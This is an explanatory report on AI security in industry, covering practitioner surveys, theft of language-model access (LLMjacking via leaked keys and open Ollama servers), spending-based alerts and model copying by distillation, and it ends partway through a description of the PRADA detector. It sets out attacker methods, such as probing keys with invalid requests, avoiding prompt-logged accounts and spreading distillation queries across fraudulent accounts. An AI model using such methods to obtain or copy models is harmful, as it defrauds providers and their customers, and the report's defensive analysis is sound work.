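Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked a larger group whether they had experienced attacks on models. In total, 139 people completed the anonymous questionnaire of 32 questions. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, so the participants probably knew more about the subject than most practitioners. They also included 35 academics without industry experience, who may have had fewer chances to see an attack.

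Twenty-four participants, or 17.3 per cent, said they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. The questionnaire then asked them to describe the most severe case, and most of the descriptions were not of attacks on a model.

| What the 24 participants described | Number |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
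| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Some of these five cases are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job applicants used spam to get better results from a hiring system. One of the poisoning reports was vague. In the other, staff at a partner company, who labelled the training data, reportedly felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work. That leaves three plausibly deliberate cases, about 2 per cent of the sample. The true number could be higher, since some of the nine unclear answers may refer to real attacks.

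About half of the participants thought the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was low or very low, and 17.2 per cent thought it was high or very high.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to learn how practitioners picture their systems and the threats to them. Each participant drew the steps data went through in a project, marked where someone might attack, and then discussed several attacks that the researchers described.

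One participant from a cybersecurity company had seen "plenty of cases" in which ordinary criminals exploited gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud. The criminals probably did not know that researchers had a name for what they were doing. This account fits the later argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers prefer simple methods. It also suggests that a practitioner could see attacks regularly and still answer no when asked about adversarial machine learning. The same participant said that no system was perfectly secure and that defence depended on "monitoring and vigilance", which could not be fully automated.

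### Evidence that people did not know about the threat

One explanation for weak defences is that practitioners do not know attackers can deceive or copy a model, so they have no reason to look for signs of it. The low awareness in interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues and by Mink and colleagues supports this, as do practitioners' mistakes about particular attacks.

Evasion may need only the query access that customers already have. But one of Mink and colleagues' participants, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. Someone who believes this will watch for intruders on the network and ignore what customers send to the model.

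Bieringer and colleagues found similar confusion. The researchers used "backdoor" to mean a hidden trigger in a model, but one participant took it to mean malicious code in a software package. Another began to discuss evasion and ended up talking about access keys. People who mix up these threats may believe that passwords and encryption protect them from attacks that arrive as valid queries.

Eight of the 15 participants mentioned a measure that makes attacks on models harder, such as having a person check the data or retraining the model regularly. They had often adopted it for other reasons, and some didn't realise it protected their models. An interviewer who only counts defences therefore can't tell which companies made a decision about security.

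The questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues provides some statistical support. Participants who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning worked in organisations with an average of 3.45 out of seven possible security measures, compared with 2.72 for the rest. The paper's main text gives a p-value of 0.0024 for this difference, but its appendix gives 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none, so 0.0024 would be strong evidence and 0.05 is borderline. This discrepancy makes it hard to know how much to rely on the result.

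Grosse and colleagues also included an attack they had made up, in which training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Participants rated it much less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most were reading carefully. Some still reported high concern about it.

### Evidence that they had other priorities

The other explanation is that organisations made a reasonable judgement. They had limited time and money, attacks on models seemed rare, and phishing and malware were already doing damage. On this view, the security analyst who called attacks on models futuristic was setting priorities sensibly.

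Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing AI security challenges before mentioning any particular attack. They sorted the answers by topic and counted 52 mentions of data problems such as leaks and unsafe sharing, 35 of ordinary security issues such as user access, and 21 of attacks on models. One participant said that traditional attacks also applied to AI and were still the most common.

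Many participants also gave specific reasons why an attack did not apply to them. The most frequent argument against poisoning, made 14 times, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Several said that nobody outside the company could query their model, so nobody could copy it, and three said that they replaced their model so often that a copy would soon be worthless. Participants had to understand an attack to argue this way, but their arguments were not necessarily correct. The sabotage by labelling staff, for example, came from people who had legitimate access to the data.

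In Bieringer and colleagues' interviews, seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain from fooling the company's model. Participants expressed no such doubts about ordinary attacks. They assumed, for instance, that someone would try to steal a password.

The weakness of this reasoning is that people judged how common attacks were by what they had noticed. One participant's company let users upload images, and some users might have tried to get around the system. The participant had not seen much of this and concluded that poisoning was not really a concern. That conclusion would be sound if the company checked its uploads for signs of poisoning, but much weaker if it did not.

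The small number of cases in Grosse and colleagues' survey still suggests that very damaging attacks on models were uncommon in 2022. An attack that costs a company a lot of money often comes to light without special monitoring, through an unexpected bill or a customer's complaint. The survey is much weaker evidence about model copying or training data extraction, because the victim's system keeps working normally.

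The interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that practitioners both knew little about attacks on models and gave defence a low priority. Nearly half of the 21 participants had never heard of such attacks. At least 11 had, but only one participant had put a defence in place. Ignorance cannot explain why the other ten or more had not. Their knowledge was often shallow, but they also had short deadlines, tight budgets and nobody responsible for the task. Teaching practitioners about attacks would probably have persuaded some of them to act, but many others would also have needed evidence that attackers were interested in their company.

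### Did attacks lead to defences?

Grosse and colleagues tested whether organisations that had been attacked, or expected to be, had more defences. They gave participants a list of seven measures: documentation, guidelines, technical mitigations, fail-safe plans, human oversight, incident response and security testing. They then used ordinal regression to look for factors that predicted how many of these an organisation used. This method estimates whether a higher value on one factor goes with more measures when the other factors stay the same.

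| Factor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventions already experienced | 0.18 | 0.012 |
| Estimated risk of an attack in the next 12 months | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| Maturity of the organisation's AI projects | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Size of the organisation | 0.01 | 0.87 |

A positive coefficient means the factor is associated with more measures. Experience of attacks, expected risk and maturity all had a statistically significant link with the number of measures, but organisation size did not. The result for size is surprising because only large companies and government bodies in Siva Kumar and colleagues' sample were ready to assign staff.

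The result is consistent with organisations defending their models after an attack or when they expect one, but the survey cannot establish this because participants answered it only once. They reported the attacks they had experienced and the measures they currently had, but not which came first.

Defences could easily come before reported attacks, because some defences help people notice attacks. Suppose attackers hit 20 out of every 100 organisations, whether or not they have defences. Of the 20 that are hit, 15 notice if they have security testing and incident response, but only three notice if they don't. A survey would then find that 15 per cent of well-defended organisations reported an attack, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. Defences and reported attacks would be correlated even though no attack had led anyone to install a defence.

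A third factor, industry, could also produce both. A company that detects fraud attracts people who want to evade its models, and it employs security staff because of its business. The regression controlled for size and maturity but not for industry. Grosse and colleagues separately found that participants from IT security companies rated several attacks as more relevant than other participants did, as the experience of Cylance and Proofpoint would suggest.

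The answers also came from individuals, and people interested in security are more likely to know about both their employer's past incidents and its defences. A colleague at the same company might have reported fewer of each. Estimates of risk may be skewed in a similar way, because a team that has just tested its model and found weaknesses may expect more attacks as a result.

To find out whether organisations saw attacks before they added defences, researchers would need to question the same organisations repeatedly, or record the dates of the first known attack and of each new defence. In Mink and colleagues' study, a defence intelligence team apparently introduced its requirements because it kept seeing attacks, so the attacks seem to have come first there. But this is one person's description of an employer unusually exposed to attacks.

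The regression also concerns security measures in general. The list of measures did not include monitoring, so an organisation could score three points for documentation, guidelines and a fail-safe plan without recording the queries its model received. Incident response is the closest item to monitoring, but the analysis used only the total score.

### What has changed since

These studies describe the years before 2024, and there is little newer research of the same kind. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals with backgrounds in security, machine learning and privacy. They recruited some at a conference in 2023 and others through a university's alumni network, so the answers may be considerably older than the paper. Five said they had come across security vulnerabilities while working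 on machine learning projects, but the figure doesn't show how many had seen an attacker use one.

Kakkad and colleagues found that participants with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning had no significant effect. This broadly agrees with Grosse and colleagues, who found that knowledge of attacks on models raised concern more consistently than general machine learning knowledge. But Kakkad and colleagues had only 12 participants, so a single different answer could have changed their conclusion about the two backgrounds. The p-values for security were 0.017 and 0.035, and one of those for machine learning was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

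The same paper includes a small test of whether teaching changes people's minds. Fifteen students tried two security puzzles, one of which was to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified a cookie. Afterwards, more of them rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students had volunteered and were interested in security, and the researchers questioned them straight after the exercise, so the result does not show that training leads anyone to defend a model at work.

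Neither part of the paper measures how many organisations monitor their models. The larger 2026 surveys of installed controls are a better guide to that. The paper supports the view that people with security training worry more about attacks, but it cannot show whether ignorance or low priority is the bigger obstacle today.

Some of the reasons that practitioners gave in 2022 have become harder to defend. A company whose model ran on internal data and answered only its own staff could argue that attackers had no access to it, but a bank with a public chatbot cannot make that argument. The earlier studies concentrated on evasion, poisoning, copying and leaks of training data, so their participants were judging different risks from those that a company using language models faces in 2026.

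## Theft of access to language models

Some practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed in 2022 doubted that anyone had a motive to attack their company's model. That is harder to argue for language models, because stolen access to one is useful to almost anyone. The thief may have no interest in the company or its customers, and only want to use an expensive model, or sell access to it, while the company pays.

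### Leaked keys and open servers

A customer of a paid model service often identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that its software sends with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another.) Anyone who has the key can send requests, and the provider charges the key's owner for them. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against a group of alleged thieves, describes two ways that criminals obtain keys. They use purpose-built tools to find keys that programmers have left in published code, and they copy keys from private systems during break-ins.

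Thieves can also gain access without a key when an organisation runs a model on its own computers, often with a free program called Ollama, and leaves the server open to the internet. According to Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, Ollama has no built-in login by default. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners frequently change that setting, and anyone can then use the model unless a firewall or password blocks them. Thieves can find these servers through Shodan and Censys, search engines that index machines connected to the internet.

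A company may put a proxy server between its staff and several paid language model services, and store the API keys on the proxy. A thief who finds the proxy unprotected can use all of the services without seeing a key.

A criminal can sell stolen access through his own proxy. He loads it with stolen keys and gives each buyer a login. When a buyer sends a prompt, the proxy adds one of the stolen keys, forwards the request to the real service and passes back the answer. The buyer never sees the key, so he cannot copy or resell it. If an owner revokes one key, the seller can switch to another.

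*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes silver.inc, a marketplace for stolen access to language models. It offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the usual price, a discount that can still be profitable for a seller who pays nothing for the models. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

People buy stolen access for various reasons. CyberInsider reported that most of the prompts in a 2024 study by the cloud security company Sysdig were for role-playing, and that many of the attacks came from countries such as Russia, where the major providers restrict access. A few attackers may want only to hurt the victim. Business Standard (2026), reporting on research by the security company CrowdStrike, distinguishes theft of access for the attacker's own use from "cost harvesting", in which the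 attacker runs up the victim's bill on purpose.

### From Sysdig's first report to Storm-2139

Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who took cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services. It checked for access to a model by sending a deliberately invalid request and reading the error message, which differed depending on whether the account had access.

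The attackers also checked whether the account kept records of prompts. Amazon's standard activity log, CloudTrail, records that someone called a model but not the prompt or the answer, which customers must turn on a separate log to keep. The developers of one proxy program found in the investigation say it will not use any Amazon key with this separate logging enabled, supposedly to protect privacy. Logging prompts may therefore deter some thieves as well as help investigators.

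Brucato estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. He assumed that a thief used Anthropic's Claude 2 model up to the limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four Amazon regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. That comes to $11,520 a day per region, or $46,080 in total. The estimate is a maximum based on 2024 prices and limits, and no victim is known to have received such a bill.

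A second study, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, reported that requests rose tenfold during July 2024 and that the number of attacking addresses doubled over the first half of the year. The two figures cover different periods, so they cannot show how much of the growth came from new thieves and how much from heavier use by existing ones.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys for Azure OpenAI to generate prohibited images. It sued ten unidentified people that December, and in February 2025 it named four of them, who were from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often for payment; and users, who made the images. A court order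 allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

These are a plaintiff's allegations, and some details are uncertain. Microsoft publicly announced that the stolen keys came from public sources, but said in its amended complaint that it is unclear exactly how the group obtained all of them. After the lawsuit became public, Microsoft's lawyers received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. One sender claimed that a single proxy had over 3,500 users, which would make this a sizeable business, but the sender may have had reasons to exaggerate.

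Microsoft discovered the theft through prohibited content, according to the complaint, which does not mention a customer with an unexpected bill. Azure OpenAI runs classifiers over prompts and answers, looks for repeated abuse by the same customer, and lets authorised employees review flagged material. A thief who generated only permitted content would not have set off these checks. Three of the unnamed defendants had allegedly gained access without appearing to produce any prohibited content.

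By 2026, thieves were also using their victims' own servers. Sysdig traces the thefts from stolen cloud credentials in 2024, through a black market in 2025, to open Ollama servers. In June 2026, Sysdig recorded an attacker using stolen model capacity to run an automated hacking tool. The owner of an open server may therefore be paying for the thief's electricity and helping to attack someone else.

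### What the honeypots recorded

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. Three security companies set up honeypots that looked like badly protected AI servers.

| | GreyNoise | Cohen and Fogel, of Pillar Security | Zenity Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Ollama servers | AI servers with common configuration mistakes | Servers for Ollama and three other AI programs |
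| Period | October 2025 to January 2026 | Between December 2025 and January 2026 | 22 February to 3 June 2026 |
| Recorded | 91,403 sessions | About 35,000 sessions | About 60,000 requests to see whether a server was working, and about 31,000 for its list of models |

Nearly nine tenths of GreyNoise's sessions (80,469) came from one campaign that began on 28 December and lasted eleven days. Whoever ran it used only two internet addresses to try more than 73 model endpoints (addresses at which software can reach a model), looking for proxies that would give them free use of commercial services. Their most common prompt was "hi", sent 32,716 times. They also asked how many states there are in the United States, probably to find out, without raising suspicion, which model was answering.

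GreyNoise judged this to be a professional attacker building a list of targets, partly because both addresses had a history of trying to exploit other software. It was less worried about the other campaign, which tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers. Researchers often use that technique to test for vulnerabilities, so GreyNoise thought the people behind it were probably researchers or "bug bounty" hunters, who find flaws for rewards. It added that the scale and a burst of activity over Christmas suggested that some were pushing the limits of acceptable research. Organisations often have to judge visitors' intentions from logs of their actions, and when similar activity appeared in spring 2026, Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* attributed it to attackers.

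In the Pillar study, Cohen and Fogel report 35,000 sessions over 40 days, which is 875 a day, but they give the daily average as 972, which implies a period of 36 days. They don't give exact start and end dates, so it is impossible to tell which figure is wrong. Perhaps the decoys were offline for four days. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that attackers were probing these servers regularly.

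SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* links all 35,000 sessions to the group behind silver.inc, but Cohen and Fogel's full report attributes them to several groups. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign aimed at servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. The report does not give the number of sessions that came from the resale operation.

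The GreyNoise and Pillar studies also overlap. One of GreyNoise's two addresses, the source of 30,514 sessions, is the address that Cohen and Fogel link to silver.inc. They believe the group used it to test servers before reselling access to them. If they are right, this supports GreyNoise's suspicion that the campaign was compiling a list of targets. The overlap also means that adding the two studies' totals would partly count the same attacker twice.

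### From attempts on decoys to real victims

Honeypots are a good way to show that attackers are looking for a particular kind of system. A decoy has no real customers, so every visitor is a scanner, a researcher, an attacker or someone who arrived by mistake. The visitors' prompts also show how thieves test a server, which helps defenders write alerts.

The counts don't show how many organisations lost anything. An attacker who sends "hi" to a decoy 30,000 times has stolen very little, and may have sent the same message to real servers that didn't respond. Zenity Labs notes that none of the requests it recorded was a complete attack on its own. A decoy that imitates an open server also provides little evidence about leaked keys, because a thief with a valid key can use the paid service directly.

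Large totals are normal for honeypots of any kind. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) describes general-purpose decoys at the University of Dhaka that recorded about 5,250 attacks a day, several times Pillar's average. The comparison is rough because each study counts differently. GreyNoise's figures are also hard to combine with each other. The counts for its five most common prompts add up to 88,570, more than the number of sessions in the campaign, so some sessions probably contained several prompts.

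Many open servers may themselves be decoys (honeypots), so counting them does not solve the problem. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that over half of the machines with an open Ollama server were in a single Amazon network. Many of these ran unusually many unrelated services, which suggested they were honeypots.

GreyNoise and Pillar both have a commercial interest in the subject. GreyNoise sells information about attackers, and Pillar's report ends by describing how the company's products combat operations like this one. This is no reason to think they invented the sessions, and GreyNoise made its own findings less dramatic by expressing doubts about the smaller campaign it reported. Their claims about who the attackers are and what they plan to do deserve more caution, because an outsider cannot easily check them.

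Business Standard reports that techniques for gaining access to models made up 16 per cent of the techniques from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue in CrowdStrike's research, which covers activity the company observed between July 2025 and June 2026. This figure is a share of techniques aimed at or involving AI, not of companies or attacks.

### Alerts based on usage and cost

Because the signs of theft are in the usage record, an organisation can look for them without reading a single prompt.

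| Change | Why it may indicate theft | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or requests rise sharply | A thief or his customers are using the account | A new product, or a test of how much traffic the system can handle |
| Requests come from a new country or network | The bank's chatbot always calls the model from the same few servers | A move to another data centre |
| Someone creates a key | An intruder wants access that will survive after the bank revokes the stolen key | A new project |
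| Someone calls a model for the first time | A thief wants a more powerful model than the one the bank uses | A developer is trying out a new release |
| Many requests fail | A thief is testing what a key can do | A faulty software update |
| Someone checks the logging settings | A thief wants to know whether the bank will have a record of his prompts | An audit |

The last two signs come from behaviour Brucato observed. He published a rule for detecting the invalid requests in Amazon's standard log. Each sign can have an innocent cause, so several together are stronger evidence than one. For example, a new key that calls an unfamiliar model from another country at three in the morning warrants immediate investigation.

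These checks rely on the legitimate owner having regular habits, so they are less useful against a fraudulent account opened to copy a model, where every request comes from the attacker.

A spending limit can stop the loss even if nobody reads the alert. But a strict limit on the bank's whole account would also cut off the chatbot once it was reached, and an attacker could deliberately take the chatbot offline by using up the allowance. The bank can reduce this risk by giving each application its own key and limit, so that the theft of a key from the marketing department's prototype does not shut down customer service.

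The first step in protecting a self-run server is to require a password and block access from the internet. Cohen and Fogel also recommend limiting the rate of requests and setting alerts for obvious placeholder keys, such as those beginning with "sk-test". GreyNoise suggests watching for rapid requests to many different models and for the standard test questions. Attackers can easily change the questions, so the alert for rapid requests to many models is likely to stay useful for longer.

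### Comparing a day's spending with its usual level

Suppose the bank's chatbot costs $240 on an average day, spread evenly at $10 an hour. The daily totals have a standard deviation of $30, which measures how far they typically vary from the average. The bank sets an alert for when a day's running total passes $330, three standard deviations above the average. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, ordinary traffic will cause a false alarm about once every two years. Real traffic is less regular, so the bank should expect more false alarms than that.

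At 2 a.m. a thief starts using the bank's key at $8 a minute, the maximum rate for one region in Brucato's calculation. The chatbot has cost $20 since midnight, which leaves $310 before the total reaches the alert threshold. Together the theft and the chatbot cost $490 an hour, so the alert goes off after 38 minutes, but the final cost of the theft depends on when someone acts.

| When the bank revokes the key | What the thief has spent |
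|---|---|
| At the alert, 2.38 a.m. | About $300 |
| When the analyst starts work at 9 a.m. | $3,360 |
| When an invoice arrives after 30 days | $345,600 |

The first row assumes that spending figures reach the bank immediately. If they arrive eight hours late, the alert will come at 10.38 a.m., by which time the thief will have spent more than $4,100. The bank could set a similar alert on token counts if those arrive sooner.

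A more patient thief might spend only $60 a day. This would raise the average daily total to $300, and the alert would go off only when the chatbot's own costs were above $270, on about one day in six. The bank would get around five alerts a month, and each would look like the result of a busy day. An analyst who dealt with them one at a time might dismiss them all, costing the bank $1,800 a month. She would be more suspicious if she noticed that an alert she expected once in two years had gone off five times that month.

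The bank could catch this thief sooner by checking which models the key is used for. The chatbot always uses the same model, so his first request for any other is enough to raise an alert, even if it costs less than a cent.

### A reason to monitor that needs no belief in attacks on models

Auth0, a company that sells login software, describes LLMjacking as a new version of a familiar attack, the use of stolen or exposed credentials. The model works as intended, but for an unauthorised user. Even the security analyst who told Microsoft's researchers that attacks on models looked "futuristic" could worry about stolen access without changing her mind. A finance officer who knows nothing about machine learning can see that an invoice is too high, and the cloud security team can investigate it with the logs and alerts it already uses for other services.

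This makes the monitoring easier to justify, but it also limits what the organisation learns to look for. A bank that tracks spending, API keys and IP addresses can catch a thief without recording any prompts. It would be poorly prepared for a customer who tries to manipulate the chatbot through an ordinary conversation, because that conversation would cost no more than any other.

The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. Brucato, GreyNoise, and Cohen and Fogel describe what attackers did, but not whether victims introduced monitoring afterwards. It is reasonable to expect a company to do so after a large bill. In the Storm-2139 case, however, the provider noticed the misuse while looking for prohibited content. Providers and customers may have different reasons to monitor the same requests.

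Organisations that run models on their own hardware, as the victims with open Ollama servers do, also have less financial reason to monitor for theft. They don't pay for each request, so the theft doesn't appear on an invoice. The signs are busy processors, slower answers and perhaps a higher electricity bill, which an engineer may mistake for a capacity problem.

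## Copying a model by querying it

A copier uses a model's answers to train one of his own, unlike a thief who uses the model itself through a stolen key. The copier may pay for every query, so the bills may not reveal the copying. The company that built the model bears most of the loss, because it now has a competitor that avoided much of the cost of development.

### Copying a loan model with three queries

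In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues used queries to copy models on BigML and Amazon, two commercial services that offered machine learning over the internet. Their attacks used ordinary features of these services, such as confidence scores, which are the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

For a simple model, a few scores are enough. Suppose the bank's loan model takes an applicant's income and debt, both in units of $50,000, and returns the probability *p* that the applicant will repay. It uses logistic regression, which has this formula:

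p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b))

The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are all that the model learned in training. A copier can rearrange the formula to find them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b

Each answer from the bank gives him one equation. He has three unknowns, so he needs three well-chosen queries.

| Income | Debt | Bank's answer (p) | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the copier learns |
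|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −1 |

His copy now agrees with the bank's model on every applicant, apart from rounding errors. An alert for unusual query volume would not catch this, because nobody could set it to go off after three queries.

Tramèr and colleagues called this an equation-solving attack, and devised a different method for decision trees. They thought the most obvious defence was to return less information. For example, the bank could answer only "approve" or "refuse". A copier could still train a model on those answers, though less effectively.

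### Training one language model on another's answers

A large language model has far too many parameters for anyone to find them this way. The copier instead collects prompts, sends them to the model he wants to copy (the "teacher") and saves its answers. He then trains his own model (the "student") to make those answers more likely. In the standard method, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise this quantity:

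L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student would give the same answer. The student gets better at the kinds of task in the prompts, so a copier who wants a good programming model sends programming tasks. The student does not become identical to the teacher.

Copiers particularly want reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, because these show the student model how to reach an answer. Copiers can also use the teacher model to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude score answers against a set of criteria, which would let DeepSeek reward its own model for good ones.

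Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper model, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons to keep a model confidential. The model can give its owner a business advantage, and an attacker can use a copy to develop inputs that also deceive the original, as the researchers who copied Proofpoint's email scores did. The first reason is enough for the developer of a leading language model, which spends heavily on training and earns the money back by selling access. A competitor that copies the model cheaply can undercut the developer.

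### The disclosures of February 2026

Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. One instruction told Gemini to write its reasoning in the same language as the user's question. Google concluded from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

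Google did not name anyone. It attributed most such attempts to private companies and researchers, and a spokesperson told NBC News that the attempts came from around the world, according to TechBriefly (2026). By April, Mahmood, a witness at a congressional hearing, was listing Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms, a more specific claim than the spokesperson's.

In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models for distillation, as Reuters reported in an article carried by The News. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing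 their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese companies had moved on from extracting reasoning to more complex methods, including generating and cleaning large amounts of training data.

Anthropic published the most detail. On 23 February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers.

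### Larger numbers from June to September

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September the figure had risen to 151 million exchanges. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that seven Chinese laboratories had attacked Claude since its first disclosure. The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

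| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | – | More than 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Named again |

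Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. The increase could mean that the laboratories copied more, that Anthropic became better at detecting the copying, or both. The February figures cover campaigns that lasted weeks to months, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

Some of this traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as output from its own model, Kimi.

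The US government publicly sided with the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September security advisory, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of copying US models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list.

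### How the companies recognised the copiers

In Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt copiers sent, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many customers might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

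Links between accounts were another sign. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading the work among them. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata (the technical details sent with a prompt) and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

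The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate, and volumes of traffic typical of a large company. Most of these checks, much like those for stolen keys, need only account and billing records. But detecting prompts that ask for reasoning traces requires examining the text.

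### What the accused said, and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. China's government rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

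In the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng defends the companies. He calls distillation a widely used technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to slow China's progress, but he does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of copiers three months after the article.

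Western critics have a different objection. Computer Weekly points out that many people accuse the same US developers of training their models on other people's work without permission. This makes the developers' complaint look hypocritical, but doesn't show that it is false.

Anthropic can count its own accounts and exchanges, so outsiders have no particular reason to doubt that it received a lot of suspicious traffic. Identifying the laboratory behind the traffic is harder, especially when a proxy serves many customers. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its February attributions, but it has not published the logs or metadata that others would need to check them.

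The effect on the copiers' models is the least certain. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate, because its February post argued that Chinese laboratories' progress depended significantly on copying and that the United States should therefore keep restricting exports of advanced chips.

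The advisory adds the backing of three government agencies, but perhaps not much independent evidence, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. It also contains at least one mistake. It says that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

### PRADA

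Researchers had published methods for detecting copiers years before these disclosures. Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to detect attempts to copy classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. They had noticed that attackers often create many artificial examples from a few real ones, which gives the distances between their queries an unusual pattern.

Suppose the bank has a model that sorts photographs of documents into passports, driving licences and so on. PRADA follows these steps for each client:

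1. When a new photograph *x* arrives, PRADA compares it with the client's stored photographs that the model put in the same category, and records the distance to the nearest one: d = min ‖x − y‖, where *y* stands for each stored photograph in turn. For images, the distance measures how much the pixels differ.
2. It stores *x* for future comparisons only if *d* is above a threshold, roughly the average minus one standard deviation of the distances for the photographs already stored. This stops the store from filling up with near-duplicates.
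3. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances, it ignores any that are more than three standard deviations from their average.
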